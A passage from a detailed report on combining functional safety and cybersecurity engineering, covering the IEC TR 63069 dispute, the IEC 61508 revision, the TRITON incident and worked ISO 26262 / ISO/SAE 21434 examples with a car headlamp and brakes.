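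The IEC group's work led to Working Group 20, which wrote IEC TR 63069. According to Schoitsch and colleagues, its members replaced a vague notion of "interference" between safety and security with interaction points between the two teams. They also decided to start with a technical report instead of a technical specification, because a report would be easier to agree on.

A proposal for the software part of IEC 61508, based partly on EMC2's work, went to a meeting in Tokyo in April 2016. Under it, engineers would protect configuration data against unauthorised changes and, where relevant, test safety software with malicious input. AQUAS participants later reported contributing to the same revision. A proposal is weaker evidence of influence than a published requirement, because committees reject some ideas. For example, they could not agree on linking SILs to the assurance levels of the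 Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products.

Timing mattered as well. A project usually lasts three years and has its best results near the end, while writing or revising a standard takes five years or more. EMC2's work happened to coincide with the revision of ISO 26262. The third year of an earlier project, MOGENTES, also happened to coincide with the last stage of work on IEC 61508, and the project's methods for generating software tests got into the standard.

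Few organisations can keep up committee work for that long. In *Final report on the results of the standardisation survey*, Schmittner (2021) surveyed a later project with 40 partners. Only two partners reported helping to develop ISO 26262, and the same number reported helping with IEC 61508 and with ISO/SAE 21434. The link between research and standards therefore depends on a few people, who have also written most of the accounts of their influence. The published standards confirm that safety engineering now includes security, but they do not show whose proposals led to the change.

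### Tools and everyday use

Among the analysis methods, EVITA's risk method is the clearest example of commercial use after the original project. ANSYS's commercial program medini analyze supports the method, so companies can use it without any connection to the project. Bramberger and colleagues applied the method with this program.

It is harder to tell what became of the open-source tools. AMASS researchers got EPF Composer working again, and the open-source project OpenCert hosted the complete AMASS platform. AQUAS produced 16 prototype tools, some of them open source. Free software can remain available after a project's funding ends even if nobody uses it, and the published evaluations come largely from people connected with the projects. For example, Gallina's *Quantitative evaluation of tailoring within SPICE-compliant security-informed safety-oriented process lines* assessed the approach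 behind the AMASS process models, but she had helped to develop that approach and AMASS funded the study.

Companies were slower to change how they organised their work. In 2019 Pomante and colleagues described industry as "quite reluctant" to give joint analysis to a co-engineering team, because separate safety and security departments were well established. SECREDAS (2018 to 2021), led by the chip maker NXP, extended the work to privacy and covered cars, railways and health care. Shan (2019), in *State-of-the-art Analysis and Applicability of Standards*, analysed a questionnaire in which the project's partners reported that they made little use of standards linking safety and security, and relied mostly on established commercial tools. Companies that join such a project are probably more interested in co-engineering than most, so use of these standards elsewhere was unlikely to be higher.

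## Industrial control from 2017: the security environment of IEC TR 63069 and the dispute over it

In 2017, the year AQUAS began, intruders broke into the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which monitor the process and stop it when it becomes dangerous. The intruders moved through the plant's networks to the workstation that engineers used to program the controllers, then used malware, later named TRITON, to load their own code onto them. The controllers have a key switch that blocks such changes in the "run" position, but someone had left it at "program".

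In August, the intruders revealed their presence, apparently by mistake. A check in some of the controllers detected that the programs on their redundant processors no longer matched, and the controllers shut the plant down. Nobody was hurt. The owner called in investigators, who discovered the malware. The check was meant to catch faulty hardware, and a more careful intruder might have passed it.

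The target, a safety system, mattered more than the damage. A plant's ordinary control system keeps the process steady, and the safety system acts when the control system fails. Suppose a reactor overheats once in ten years and the shutdown system fails to respond once in every thousand times it is needed. If the two events are independent, the reactor overheats with no shutdown once in 10,000 years. An intruder who disables the shutdown system and then overheats the reactor causes both events together, so the figure of 10,000 years no longer holds.

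StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, refer to the first reported cyber-attack on a safety system and conclude that such systems need security measures, because an attack can invalidate the argument that a plant is safe. More broadly, they argue that networked digital technology itself creates risks that existing safety analysis does not cover.

### Separate and shared safety systems

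Engineers can connect a safety system to the rest of a plant closely, loosely or not at all. An unconnected system has its own sensors, controller and valves, and an intruder has to be on site to tamper with it. But operators cannot see its readings on their screens, and an engineer has to walk to the cabinet to find out why the plant has stopped.

A looser form of separation keeps the safety controller as its own device but links it to the control network so that operators can monitor it. A company can also buy one product family for both control and safety, with a shared network and sometimes a shared workstation. This saves money on training and spare parts, but an intruder needs only one break-in to reach both. At the Saudi plant, the safety controllers were separate devices, but the intruders reached them through the controllers' workstation, which was accessible over the network.

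IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), or IEC TR 63069, defines an industrial control system to include safety functions, whether they are physically separate or integrated. The committee responsible for the report was worried that security incidents could affect safety functions as more equipment became connected, often wirelessly. The committee wanted to know whether engineers should manage safety and security in cooperation, in one integrated system or separately.

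### What IEC TR 63069 recommends

IEC TR 63069 gives guidance on using IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, together with IEC 62443, the security series for industrial control. As a technical report, it contains recommendations but no requirements. It divides the work into two "domains". The safety domain covers the work that assigned people do under IEC 61508 and the results they produce, and the security domain covers the equivalent under IEC 62443.

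The security domain has to provide a security environment, which IEC defines as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". These include countermeasures at the edge of the environment, between the units inside it and on the units themselves. For the reactor in the earlier IEC 61508 example, they might be a firewall at the connection to the office network, a rule on which devices may send commands to the shutdown controller, and the key switch on the controller. A security environment can contain several layers of defence and is not the same as a zone in IEC 62443.

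Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, quotes the first guiding principle: "Evaluations of safety functions should be based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures." Engineers evaluating the reactor's shutdown function therefore account for broken sensors and stuck valves, but not for an intruder who falsifies the temperature reading.

The two domains are still supposed to work together. A table lists recommended activities for each stage of the life cycle, in line with the interaction points that Schoitsch and colleagues described. The safety and security risk assessments are both part of a higher-level risk assessment, and a trade-off analysis deals with conflicts between them. For example, a password on the shutdown controller keeps an intruder from changing the settings, but an operator who has forgotten it may lose seconds in an emergency. The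 engineers might require the password for changing settings but not for stopping the plant. The document also covers preparing for and handling security incidents.

The trade-off analysis takes up less than a page, while definitions take up about half of the main text. Some are needed because the two standards use the same word differently. In IEC 61508, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In IEC 62443, it is an expected loss, which depends on how likely an attacker is to exploit a given weakness and on the consequences. A safety engineer and a security engineer can therefore both call a risk "low" and mean different things.

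Ladkin was unimpressed by the table of terms with multiple definitions. By his count, six of its twelve entries have only one definition. A research project he worked on had found more than 60 terms with several definitions in the two standards and related guides, and he estimated that about 30 of these had moderately to significantly different meanings.

### Two positions on where threats belong

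Bertrand Ricque, a programme manager at the French company Safran Electronics & Defense, described the disagreement behind IEC TR 63069 in a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. He calls the security environment the heart of the conflict and gives a deliberately simplified account of two positions (Ricque, 2018, *"Protected" Environments*).

On one view, an attack is a possible cause of a dangerous failure, so it belongs in the hazard analysis with the other causes. Including it may change the requirements for the system and, in the worst case, raise the SIL. Supporters of this view consider it absurd to treat a whole car, plane or plant as free from attacks.

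On the other view, security engineers protect the safety functions from outside, so the safety requirements change little or not at all. Supporters argue that including attacks in the hazard analysis would be far too expensive and complex for industry. Ricque quotes one who wrote that, for a proper investigation of functional safety, "the system has to be considered free from security attacks".

According to Ricque, supporters of a protected environment come mainly from machinery and manufacturing, and to some extent from the process industries. They are used to handling safety with independent, dedicated hardware and software. To them, the "system" is a safety controller and its sensors, not the whole plant. It is much easier to believe that a locked cabinet with a single connection is protected than that a refinery is.

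The two approaches also differ in cost. Suppose a company sells the same safety controller to 500 plants. If the safety requirements depended on the threats at each plant, the company might need 500 analyses, and a new attack could reopen all of them. If the company assumes a security environment instead, it can have the controller approved once and tell buyers what protection to provide. A specification from the OPC Foundation, an industry body for communication standards in automation, takes this second approach. It covers only functional safety and leaves the threat analysis to whoever builds the final application. Its compliance tests exclude security because it assumes that the underlying mechanisms already provide enough security.

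This division of work is sensible as long as somebody does the part the supplier has left out. A buyer who sees that a controller has passed its safety tests may easily assume it is also secure.

### Ladkin's and Thomas's objections

Peter Bernard Ladkin of Bielefeld University, who had followed the drafts for several years, was the most persistent critic. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, summarizes the document as a short sequence of steps. Security engineers assess the threats and choose countermeasures, which together make up the security environment. Safety engineers then do their hazard analysis on the assumption that security is assured, and development continues as usual. He objects that nobody has to check before the hazard analysis whether the threat assessment is complete. If the security engineers have overlooked a threat, the safety engineers will rely on protection that doesn't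 exist.

Ladkin quotes one of the document's authors, who replied that the environment consists of "ALL countermeasures as defined in the Security Threat-Risk Assessment". This makes the definition clearer but does not answer the objection, because the quality of the countermeasures still depends on the quality of the assessment.

He prefers a definition from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which requires engineers to list their assumptions, the assets, the threats and the possible attackers. No such list can include attacks that nobody has thought of, and a hazard analysis has the same limitation. But a safety engineer can at least read the list and notice that, say, maintenance contractors are missing.

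In the message that Ricque was answering, Ladkin gives an example of what could go wrong. A control computer is in one building and the machine it controls, such as a turbine, is in another, to limit the damage if the machine destroys itself. The cables between the buildings may have one or two repeaters to strengthen the signal. Engineers who assume that the link is secure will add a checksum to catch accidental errors but see no need for encryption. An employee with access to a repeater can then intercept the messages and replace them with his own.

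The example is fair, although the document does allow a security engineer to protect the messages on the cable, preferably with the message authentication codes described earlier, because the security environment includes countermeasures between units. But the safety engineers, who design the link and know how it works, have been told not to worry about attacks, and the security engineers may not know that the repeaters are there. A code of practice from the IET, the British engineering institution, lists a "porous system boundary" among the challenges where safety and security meet.

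In the same message, Ladkin asked whether anyone knew of a civilian safety system with such an impenetrable environment, because a standard should reflect the state of the art. The definition requires only that the countermeasures are effective, and "impenetrable" is Ladkin's word. But engineers who leave attacks out of their analysis need an environment that is close to impenetrable, as do AI developers who rely on isolation when they test a model. The key switch at the Saudi plant was in place but wasn't effective when it was needed.

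Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, objected to the word "ensure" in the document's description of the security environment. Thomas (2019, *IEC TR 63069*) reads the description as meaning an environment with no vulnerabilities that could affect safety. He wrote that everyone would like such an environment, but that defining it, like defining a "magic money tree", does not help anyone to build it or to prove that they have it.

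Others on the list worried about conflicts between safety and security. Matthew Squair, in *IEC TR 63069* (2019), wondered how security engineers would know which countermeasures might harm safety. He may have been thinking of cases such as a virus scanner slowing a shutdown controller. Ladkin (2019), in a second message headed *IEC TR 63069*, replied that the technical report ignored the point. He gave the example of vending machines in an airport terminal. For maximum availability, the terminal should stay open day and night, but for security it should open only when guards are on duty. Someone has to compare the two requirements and resolve the contradiction, and he asked which standard tells engineers to do so.

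This objection goes a little too far against IEC TR 63069, which does include a trade-off analysis, though only as a recommendation. Ladkin was also addressing colleagues working on IEC 61508, some of whom wanted to separate safety and security analysis completely. His objection is much stronger against that proposal, because two fully separate teams would have no occasion to compare their analyses.

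Ladkin, one of the critics, wrote that their formal comments never reached the working group because national committees decide which comments to pass on. He said that individual members of the group did see the comments and chose to ignore them. The critics took their case to the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in York in February 2020. Ladkin's *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (2020) criticised an "overly-strong" notion of the security environment and an incomplete kind of risk analysis. Thomas's *A Comment on IEC TR 63069* (2020) called the document a misleading guide. CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical technology, had approved the document in January 2020. The European edition, IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), passed its review unchanged in February 2026.

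The two positions are easier to reconcile than the tone of the exchange suggests. Supporters of the protected environment have a good case for keeping attacks out of the SIL calculation, since nobody has a failure rate for intruders, but the critics are also on good ground in wanting the hazard analysis to cover attacks. For the reactor, engineers could calculate the SIL of the shutdown function as if the countermeasures worked, and separately consider what happens if they don't. The vessel would then burst, which is a reason to fit the spring-loaded relief valve from the STPA-Sec example. Engineers who only assumed that the countermeasures worked would have no reason to look for such a measure.

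### The third edition of IEC 61508

The dispute moved to the revision of IEC 61508 while IEC TR 63069 was still unpublished. The 2010 edition recommends a security threat analysis in some cases but does not require one. Ladkin proposed changing "should" to "shall" in two places, so that engineers would have to consider security vulnerabilities in the hazard analysis, then write and meet security requirements that address them. He called the proposal minimal because it left the methods to other standards. A rival proposal would have explicitly excluded security analysis from IEC 61508, including from its hazard analysis.

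The draft that IEC sent to national committees in February 2025 lies between the two, though on hazard analysis it is closer to Ladkin's. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis for all relevant phases of the life cycle. A team analysing the reactor could no longer leave out the intruder who falsifies the temperature.

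After the hazard analysis, the draft contains little about attackers. It leaves precautions against people who might damage a safety system, and the security policies and services that a system may need, to IEC 62443 and other security standards. For coordination between safety and security, it refers engineers to IEC TR 63069, which advises them to assume that countermeasures are effective. Engineers can comply with both documents by considering attacks in the hazard analysis and then evaluating the safety functions as if the countermeasures worked, but they will have to work this out for themselves.

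The 2025 draft also contains a sentence that comes close to the second half of Ladkin's proposal. It says that if a security assessment has identified a reasonably foreseeable risk, it is "essential" that engineers take measures in all relevant phases to protect functional safety. That is weaker than "shall", the word IEC uses for requirements. The published scope of IEC's 2026 version, which has the same title, omits the sentence and limits the security requirements to the hazard and risk analysis. If the full text omits it too, IEC 61508 will require engineers to look for threats, but any duty to act on them will have to come from other standards.

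Voting on the 2026 version closes on 13 November 2026, so the outcome was still open in early October. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition, about 17 years after the second.

The 2025 draft of the revision also clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence, sorting AI software into three technology classes. The draft covers class I, but covers class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, engineers can apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs the software, but the draft does not cover the software itself.

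### Replacing IEC TR 63069

In December 2020, IEC published a second document, *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (IEC PAS 63325). It had only 18 pages and gave requirements and suggestions for coordinating safety and security at typical stages of existing life cycles, without proposing a new one. IEC withdrew it in January 2025.

Its content may survive in a successor to both documents. PERA's *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*, a set of undated training slides by the Australian engineer Ian Gibson, reports that a committee is combining IEC PAS 63325 and IEC TR 63069 into a technical specification, IEC TS 63069. Gibson, who has worked on the standards for process plants, describes a joint process from the draft. For the reactor, it might go like this:

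1. The safety engineers analyse the hazards, find that overheating could burst the vessel, and assign the shutdown function to a safety controller.
2. The team makes a first security assessment, using the worst consequences from the hazard analysis. Since an attack on the safety controller could kill people, the controller gets a high priority.
3. The team divides the plant into zones and conduits, puts the safety controller in a zone of its own, and writes the first safety requirements.
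4. If the initial risk is higher than the company can tolerate, the team makes a detailed security assessment with specific attack scenarios, such as an intruder who reaches the engineering workstation.
5. The team writes the security requirements and consolidates them with the safety requirements. If too much risk remains, it goes back and changes the design.

Control, safety and security engineers do this together with people who know the process, late in preliminary engineering but before the budget and schedule are final. If they cannot find an acceptable solution, they reconsider what the plant is supposed to do.

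Ladkin had looked for a place where engineers could resolve contradictions, and the consolidation in the last step provides one. The detailed assessment also starts from the hazards, so security engineers know what they are protecting. However, engineers still complete the safety analysis before the first security assessment. A team that never returns to the safety analysis could miss an attack that creates a hazard no fault would cause. Bosch's proposal to derive the threat analysis from the HARA has the same weakness.

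It is not yet clear how binding the new document will be. Gibson's slides for PERA describe the draft as purely informative. DIN's *Framework for safety and security*, the entry for the German version of the project, which began in April 2025, describes the planned content as "requirements and recommendations".

### Machinery and European law

Machinery makers, many of whom favoured the protected environment, have their own guidance in IEC TS 63074, *Safety of machinery* (2023). It identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for a machine's safety-related control system, and covers vulnerabilities in that system and in other parts of the machine through which an attacker could reach it. The countermeasures it lists include checking who is using the system, restricting data flow and responding to events in time. For example, the manufacturer of a robot cell would consider whether someone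 could use the remote maintenance connection to switch off the sensor that stops the robot when a person comes near.

The European Union has gone further and made protection against attacks part of machine safety law. Its Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical hardware, software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable third-party attacks that could cause a hazardous situation. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on this protection, prEN 50742, to show manufacturers how to comply.

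The regulation makes the assumption of a protected environment harder to rely on, but does not forbid it. A manufacturer that sells a press to hundreds of factories has no control over their firewalls. It can either build the protection into the press or tell buyers exactly what protection the factory has to provide and rely on them to read the manual.

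## Running ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 together

The committees for road vehicles avoided most of the dispute over IEC TR 63069 by requiring less. Their two standards, ISO 26262 for functional safety and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity, require a car company to keep its safety and security engineers in contact with each other, but largely let the company decide what the engineers do with that contact.

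The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires communication channels between functional safety and related disciplines, such as cybersecurity. Ward (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, found it interesting that this requirement is among those for a safety culture. An annex describes possible points of contact between the two disciplines during safety management, the concept phase, development and after production starts. The annex is guidance only and is written from a safety engineer's point of view.

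Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024) explain in *TOMSAC* that ISO/SAE 21434 contains the matching requirement. ISO and SAE published the standard partly to help manufacturers comply with UN Regulation 155, which makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types. The standard, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE, 2021), does not prescribe specific technology or solutions. Neither it nor ISO 26262 prescribes a joint analysis, so a company can do its hazard analysis (HARA) and threat analysis (TARA) separately as long as the two teams communicate.

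### A headlamp in the hazard analysis

Annex H of ISO/SAE 21434 contains a worked threat analysis of a car's headlamps. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2022) adds a safety analysis of the same system, so readers can follow one product through both standards. All the ratings are illustrative.

Both analyses start from a definition of the item. The driver's switch sends a signal to the body control unit, which sends a lamp request over a CAN bus to the power switch. A camera detects approaching cars so that the lamp can change from high to low beam. A gateway connects these parts to the diagnostic port and to the navigation unit, which has Bluetooth and cellular connections.

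These outside connections are not part of the item, so a safety engineer might leave them off the drawing. The security engineers need them shown because an attacker would probably start there. If the two teams share one definition, it has to cover the item's surroundings too.

Dantas and Nigam rate a headlamp that switches off during night driving as severity S3, exposure E3 and controllability C3. These add up to 9, which makes the hazard ASIL C. Their code for the same example uses E4, which would make it ASIL D. This is probably a slip, but exposure is also the rating that analysts find hardest to agree on. Their other hazard is a lamp that stays on low beam when no car is approaching. They rate it S1, E4 and C2, which add up to 7, or ASIL A.

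The safety goal for the ASIL C hazard is that the lamp keeps working after the body control unit's first wrong output and goes to a safe state after the second.

### The same headlamp in the threat analysis

Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, retell the Annex H example. With the treatment decision added, the TARA has seven steps:

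1. **Assets.** The team lists what needs protection, and whether it needs confidentiality, integrity or availability. One asset is the lamp request, which needs integrity. The team also describes the damage if this protection fails. Here the lamp goes off at medium speed at night and the car hits a tree.
2. **Threat scenarios.** The team describes what could cause the damage. Someone forges the lamp request, and the power switch receives "off".
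3. **Impact ratings.** The team rates the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The collision is severe for safety.
4. **Attack paths.** The attacker breaks into the navigation unit over Bluetooth and makes it send false signals, which the gateway forwards to the power switch. Analysts can work backwards from the threat scenario, as here, or forwards from known weaknesses.
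5. **Attack feasibility.** The team rates each path as high, medium, low or very low. Annex H rates this one medium.
6. **Risk value.** A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5.
7. **Treatment.** The company avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk. It could avoid this one by disconnecting the navigation unit from the gateway, or reduce it by protecting the lamp request against forgery.

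The matrix in Annex H looks like this:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forged request has a severe impact and medium feasibility, so its risk value is 4. Annex H also describes an attacker who floods the network so that information about approaching cars does not arrive. It rates this attack as having a moderate operational impact and low feasibility, which gives a risk value of 2.

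Teams can rate feasibility by how far away the attacker can be, or with the points scheme from the emergency-braking example. For the forged request, a team might give 4 points for up to a month of work, 6 for an expert, 3 for restricted documents, 4 for having to stay near the car and 0 for ordinary equipment. The total of 17 is in the medium band. If someone then publishes a tool that lets a less skilled person forge the request in a day, the total might fall to 10. Feasibility would then be high and the risk value would rise to 5, while the hazard would stay at ASIL C.

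Marques and colleagues tried taking the ratings from CAPEC, a public catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. This gave 3 instead of 4 for the forged request and left the flooding at 2. They attribute the lower value to the way they calculate feasibility, but their own matrix would give 4 for the same feasibility if the impact were one class higher, so the difference comes from the impact. The catalogue's ratings reflect the harm that a Bluetooth attack does to a typical system, not to one that can drive into trees.

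Their agreement on the flooding attack is also less reassuring than it looks, because they add points for the skill an attack requires. An attack therefore counts as more feasible if only an expert can carry it out. If the skill scale were reversed, the flooding attack would score 3.

### Comparing the two lists

A company's existing HARA is a better source for the safety impact than an attack catalogue. ISO/SAE 21434 takes its safety impact criteria from ISO 26262, so a hazard with severity S3 corresponds to a severe impact. Dantas and Nigam match S2 with major and S1 with moderate. The risk matrix does not include exposure or controllability.

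*SaSeVAL* (Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues, 2021) describes a cross-check between the two analyses, based on the draft of ISO/SAE 21434. After a first pass through the TARA, the security experts collect the damage scenarios they assume are relevant to safety. They and the safety experts then compare these scenarios with the hazardous events in the HARA.

Some damage scenarios have a counterpart in the HARA, and the security experts can refine them with the safety team's catalogues of driving situations. Others have no counterpart because no fault would cause them. For example, an attacker with access to the cellular connection might switch off the headlamps of every car of one model on the same evening. In a HARA, the safety team considers one car at a time and assumes that the drivers around it can see.

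The low-beam problem shows a weakness in this procedure. Annex H classifies the failure as operational, but Dantas and Nigam think it could injure someone. A security expert who follows Annex H would leave it off the list for the cross-check, so the safety experts would have no chance to object. The risk value would be 2 in either case, since S1 corresponds to a moderate impact, but the category determines whether the safety experts see the failure. Comparing the complete lists would be safer, at least for a system this small.

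The comparison should also run from the HARA to the TARA. Dantas and Nigam consider a fault in the channel between the body control unit and the power switch so unlikely that they leave it out of their safety goals. But an intruder who reaches the CAN bus can easily block that channel. They therefore treat every failure in the safety analysis as a potential threat, then check whether an attacker could reach the component from outside. For the headlamp this gives six threats, since an intruder can reach both the body control unit and its channel by Bluetooth, the cellular connection or the diagnostic port. The check doesn't account for encryption, so it can raise false alarms.

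Skoglund and colleagues connected the analyses earlier, before their system had an architecture. They entered the safety goal in the TARA as an asset, with the safety manager as its owner. For a highway autopilot that may activate only on certified roads, their entry has the highest safety impact, 4, and an attack score of 24 points, which they classed as unlikely. For the headlamp, the asset would be "the lamp does not go off unintentionally". An analyst who starts from that goal, rather than from the lamp request, has reason to consider a false software update for the body control unit as well as a forged message.

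### When protection delays the light

The protective measures that teams choose after assessing the risks can create new problems. Dantas and Nigam's program recommends a firewall behind the gateway, which deals with all six threats. If that firewall is faulty, it can block legitimate messages, but this does little harm because the driver's own commands do not pass through it. A faulty firewall between the body control unit and the power switch could block those commands and leave the driver without lights.

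Safety measures can also have side effects on security. To meet the ASIL C goal, the program recommends a duplicated body control unit with fault detectors that select which copy to use. An attacker can then attack the detectors. Safety and security engineers have to review such side effects by hand, and any further measures they add may have side effects too.

Message authentication is a common source of conflict. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues point out that CAN has little bandwidth and carries only short messages, so engineers have had to use lightweight authentication. Timing can also be a problem, because ISO 26262 attaches a time limit to a safety goal, the fault tolerant time interval, within which the system must deal with a fault.

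Suppose the lamp goes dark when requests stop arriving, and the light must come back within 150 milliseconds (the figures are invented). The power switch detects the failure after 60 milliseconds and a backup unit takes over in another 40, so the light returns after 100. The security engineers then want the power switch to reject every request without a valid authentication code. Each code contains a counter, to prevent an attacker from recording an "off" message and replaying it later. The backup needs 70 milliseconds to synchronise its counter before the power switch will accept its requests. The light now returns after 170 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit.

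The teams have three options. They could let the power switch react 20 milliseconds sooner, but this leaves no margin and would cause more unnecessary switchovers. They could keep the backup's counter synchronised all the time, but this adds traffic to the bus. The third option, which seems best, is to design the power switch to keep the low beam on whenever valid requests stop. The driver then has light however long authentication takes. An attacker who blocks the messages could still drain the battery of a parked car, so the security team has to enter that in the TARA, but it is a much smaller problem than a collision.

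Sabaliauskaite and colleagues propose three meetings in the concept phase where teams could find such conflicts. In the first, the developers, safety engineers and security engineers agree on roles and schedules. In the second, held when the goals are ready, they check that every important asset is protected and fill in tables with an O where one goal supports another and an X where two goals conflict. The third covers requirements and measures.

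The headlamp example shows why they need the last meeting. The security goal "nobody can forge a lamp request" supports the safety goal "the lamp does not go off unintentionally", so the pair gets an O. The conflict appears only after someone has chosen a backup unit and a form of authentication.

### Brakes and conflicts that tables miss

*From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2025) studies interactions between safety and security more generally, with car brakes as the example. It starts from a HARA and a TARA, which companies often carry out separately, and classifies how the resulting requirements can affect each other. It covers security features that compromise safety, sets of requirements that no design can satisfy together, and what happens to requirements when the system changes.

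An invented set of three brake requirements illustrates the impossible combinations:

- The brakes respond to an emergency request within 100 milliseconds.
- The brake controller does not act on a request until it has verified the sender.
- Verification uses a strong method that takes this controller 120 milliseconds.

Any two of these requirements are compatible, but all three together are impossible to meet. Dropping the third lets the engineers choose a faster check, dropping the second lets the controller brake first and verify afterwards, and dropping the first lets it brake late. A table that compares requirements in pairs, like those of Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, would not show this conflict.

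A change to the car can also bring previously compatible requirements into conflict. Suppose a firewall in front of the brakes passes only the message types on its list. A later update lets the radar request braking with a new type of message, and the firewall discards it. The radar, the firewall and the brakes each still work as specified, but the car does not brake. Software engineers call a similar problem feature interaction, where functions that work alone interfere with each other when combined. Arnaboldi and colleagues generalise this idea, and suggest that understanding the interactions can help engineers revise a design even if they do not use formal logic.

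### How much work the standards share

As described earlier, Skoglund and colleagues found little shared work in design and much more in testing. Their result probably understates how much coordination design requires, because they scheduled the HARA and the TARA together but left out the analysis of trade-offs, which is the part that takes up both teams' time.

A test environment built for both safety and security becomes more useful after the design is finished, because the company can rerun its safety tests there whenever the security team changes the software. The need for quick patches still conflicts with the slow work of producing safety evidence, but the delay is shorter.

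Wolschke and colleagues developed a method for planning security tests that starts from safety goals. Testers take a safety goal and describe an attack that could violate it, including the traffic situation in which the attack would do the most harm. For the headlamp, they might send forged "off" requests while the car is moving on an unlit road. They then check their tests against a library of known threats. If no test covers a threat, they add one or record why the threat does not apply. The procedure links each safety goal to particular attacks, but it can be only as complete as the HARA and the threat library.

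ISO/SAE 21434 gives testers little detail, and HORIBA MIRA (2025) called its verification and validation requirements "very high-level". In October 2023, ISO and SAE began work on a technical report, ISO/SAE TR 8477, to provide more guidance. The report contains no requirements, and BSI, the British standards body, lists it as published in 2026.

### Two analyses or one

A company could also merge the HARA and the TARA. Researchers have not settled on either approach. Kavallieratos and co-workers reviewed 68 methods and found that 37 connect two separate processes and 31 combine them into one, according to a summary by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues. Of the 68 methods, 49 do not deal with resolving conflicts, so a company that merges the analyses may still leave conflicts unresolved.

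Piatek (2025) proposes a merged rating, the Weighted Safety Score, which combines hazards and threats and weights them differently in different parts of the car. It gives a manager a single view of the risks and shows where to spend money first. But the order of priorities depends on the weights, and a combined score should rise when someone publishes an attack tool, even though no part has become more likely to fail. The ASILs in the emergency-braking example have the same drawback.

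Apvrille and Li (2019) assume that a single team designs the whole system, and let that team choose safety, security or performance as the primary requirement. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues infer from this that the approach suits systems smaller than cars. A single team is more likely to notice a fault that helps an attacker, such as a firewall that crashes and lets everything through. With separate teams, the safety engineers may consider only the messages that a broken firewall blocks, while the security engineers assume that the firewall works.

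For a car manufacturer, the reasons for keeping separate processes under J3061 still apply, so two analyses that share much of their material seem the better choice. The teams can use the same item definition and severity ratings, and compare their full lists of harmful outcomes. The firewall example is a reason to add a joint session on what happens when protective measures fail.

### The next editions

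Both standards are under revision. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but ISO is preparing a third edition. The project for Part 5, on hardware, began in October 2024. ISO lists Part 6, on software, as a draft at the enquiry stage, in which national members comment and vote. ISO (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the date for the enquiry on Part 8, and BSI plans to open Part 7 for public comment on the same day.

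UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a release in 2027. That is still possible, though it leaves little time to deal with the comments. The draft of Part 6 exempts systems already in production or under development when the new edition appears, so engineers will keep using the 2018 edition for years.

Work on the second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 began in May 2024, when experts presented ideas at a meeting in Stuttgart. Krzeszewski (2024), a co-convener of the joint working group, reported that the experts had until 20 August to submit formal comments, after which the group would decide on the scope. The new edition was still in development in December 2025. *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (Krzeszewski, 2025) describes the work as improving existing concepts, introducing new ones and adding guidance. If the new editions of ISO 26262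 and ISO/SAE 21434 appear at different times, companies that have matched their HARA and TARA templates may have to match them twice.

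## Cybersecurity assurance levels compared with safety integrity levels

Everyone who works on a part, including outside suppliers, can tell from its ASIL how thorough to be. The risk value from a TARA is less suitable for this because it can change while the work is under way. In the headlamp example, a newly published tool raised the value from 4 to 5. Annex E of ISO/SAE 21434 therefore describes a separate grade, the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), which runs from 1 to 4. Higher levels call for more rigorous development and testing.

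The annex is informative, so a company can comply with the standard without using CALs. While the standard was a draft, Semiconductor Engineering's *Cybersecurity Risks In Automotive Electronics* reported that the committee was still arguing over CALs.

### Finding the level

In the concept phase, the security team gives each cybersecurity goal a CAL. It depends on the impact of a successful attack and on the attack vector, which is the kind of access the attacker needs. With a network vector, the attacker can be anywhere, for instance at the other end of a cellular connection. An adjacent vector has a limited range, as Bluetooth does. A local vector requires direct access to the system, such as plugging in a USB stick, and a physical vector means handling the hardware itself. The annex gives this example table:

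| Impact | Physical | Local | Adjacent | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | CAL2 | CAL3 | CAL4 | CAL4 |
| Major | CAL1 | CAL2 | CAL3 | CAL4 |
| Moderate | CAL1 | CAL1 | CAL2 | CAL3 |

A radio like the one in the hacked Jeep has a cellular connection and a path to the brakes. The cybersecurity goal is to prevent anyone from sending commands to the brakes through the radio. A successful attack could kill people, so the impact is severe. Because the attack vector is also network, the goal gets CAL4. To attack an airbag controller with no outside connections, someone would have to remove and open it. Setting off the airbag at speed would also have a severe impact, but the attack vector is physical, so the goal of preventing this gets CAL2.

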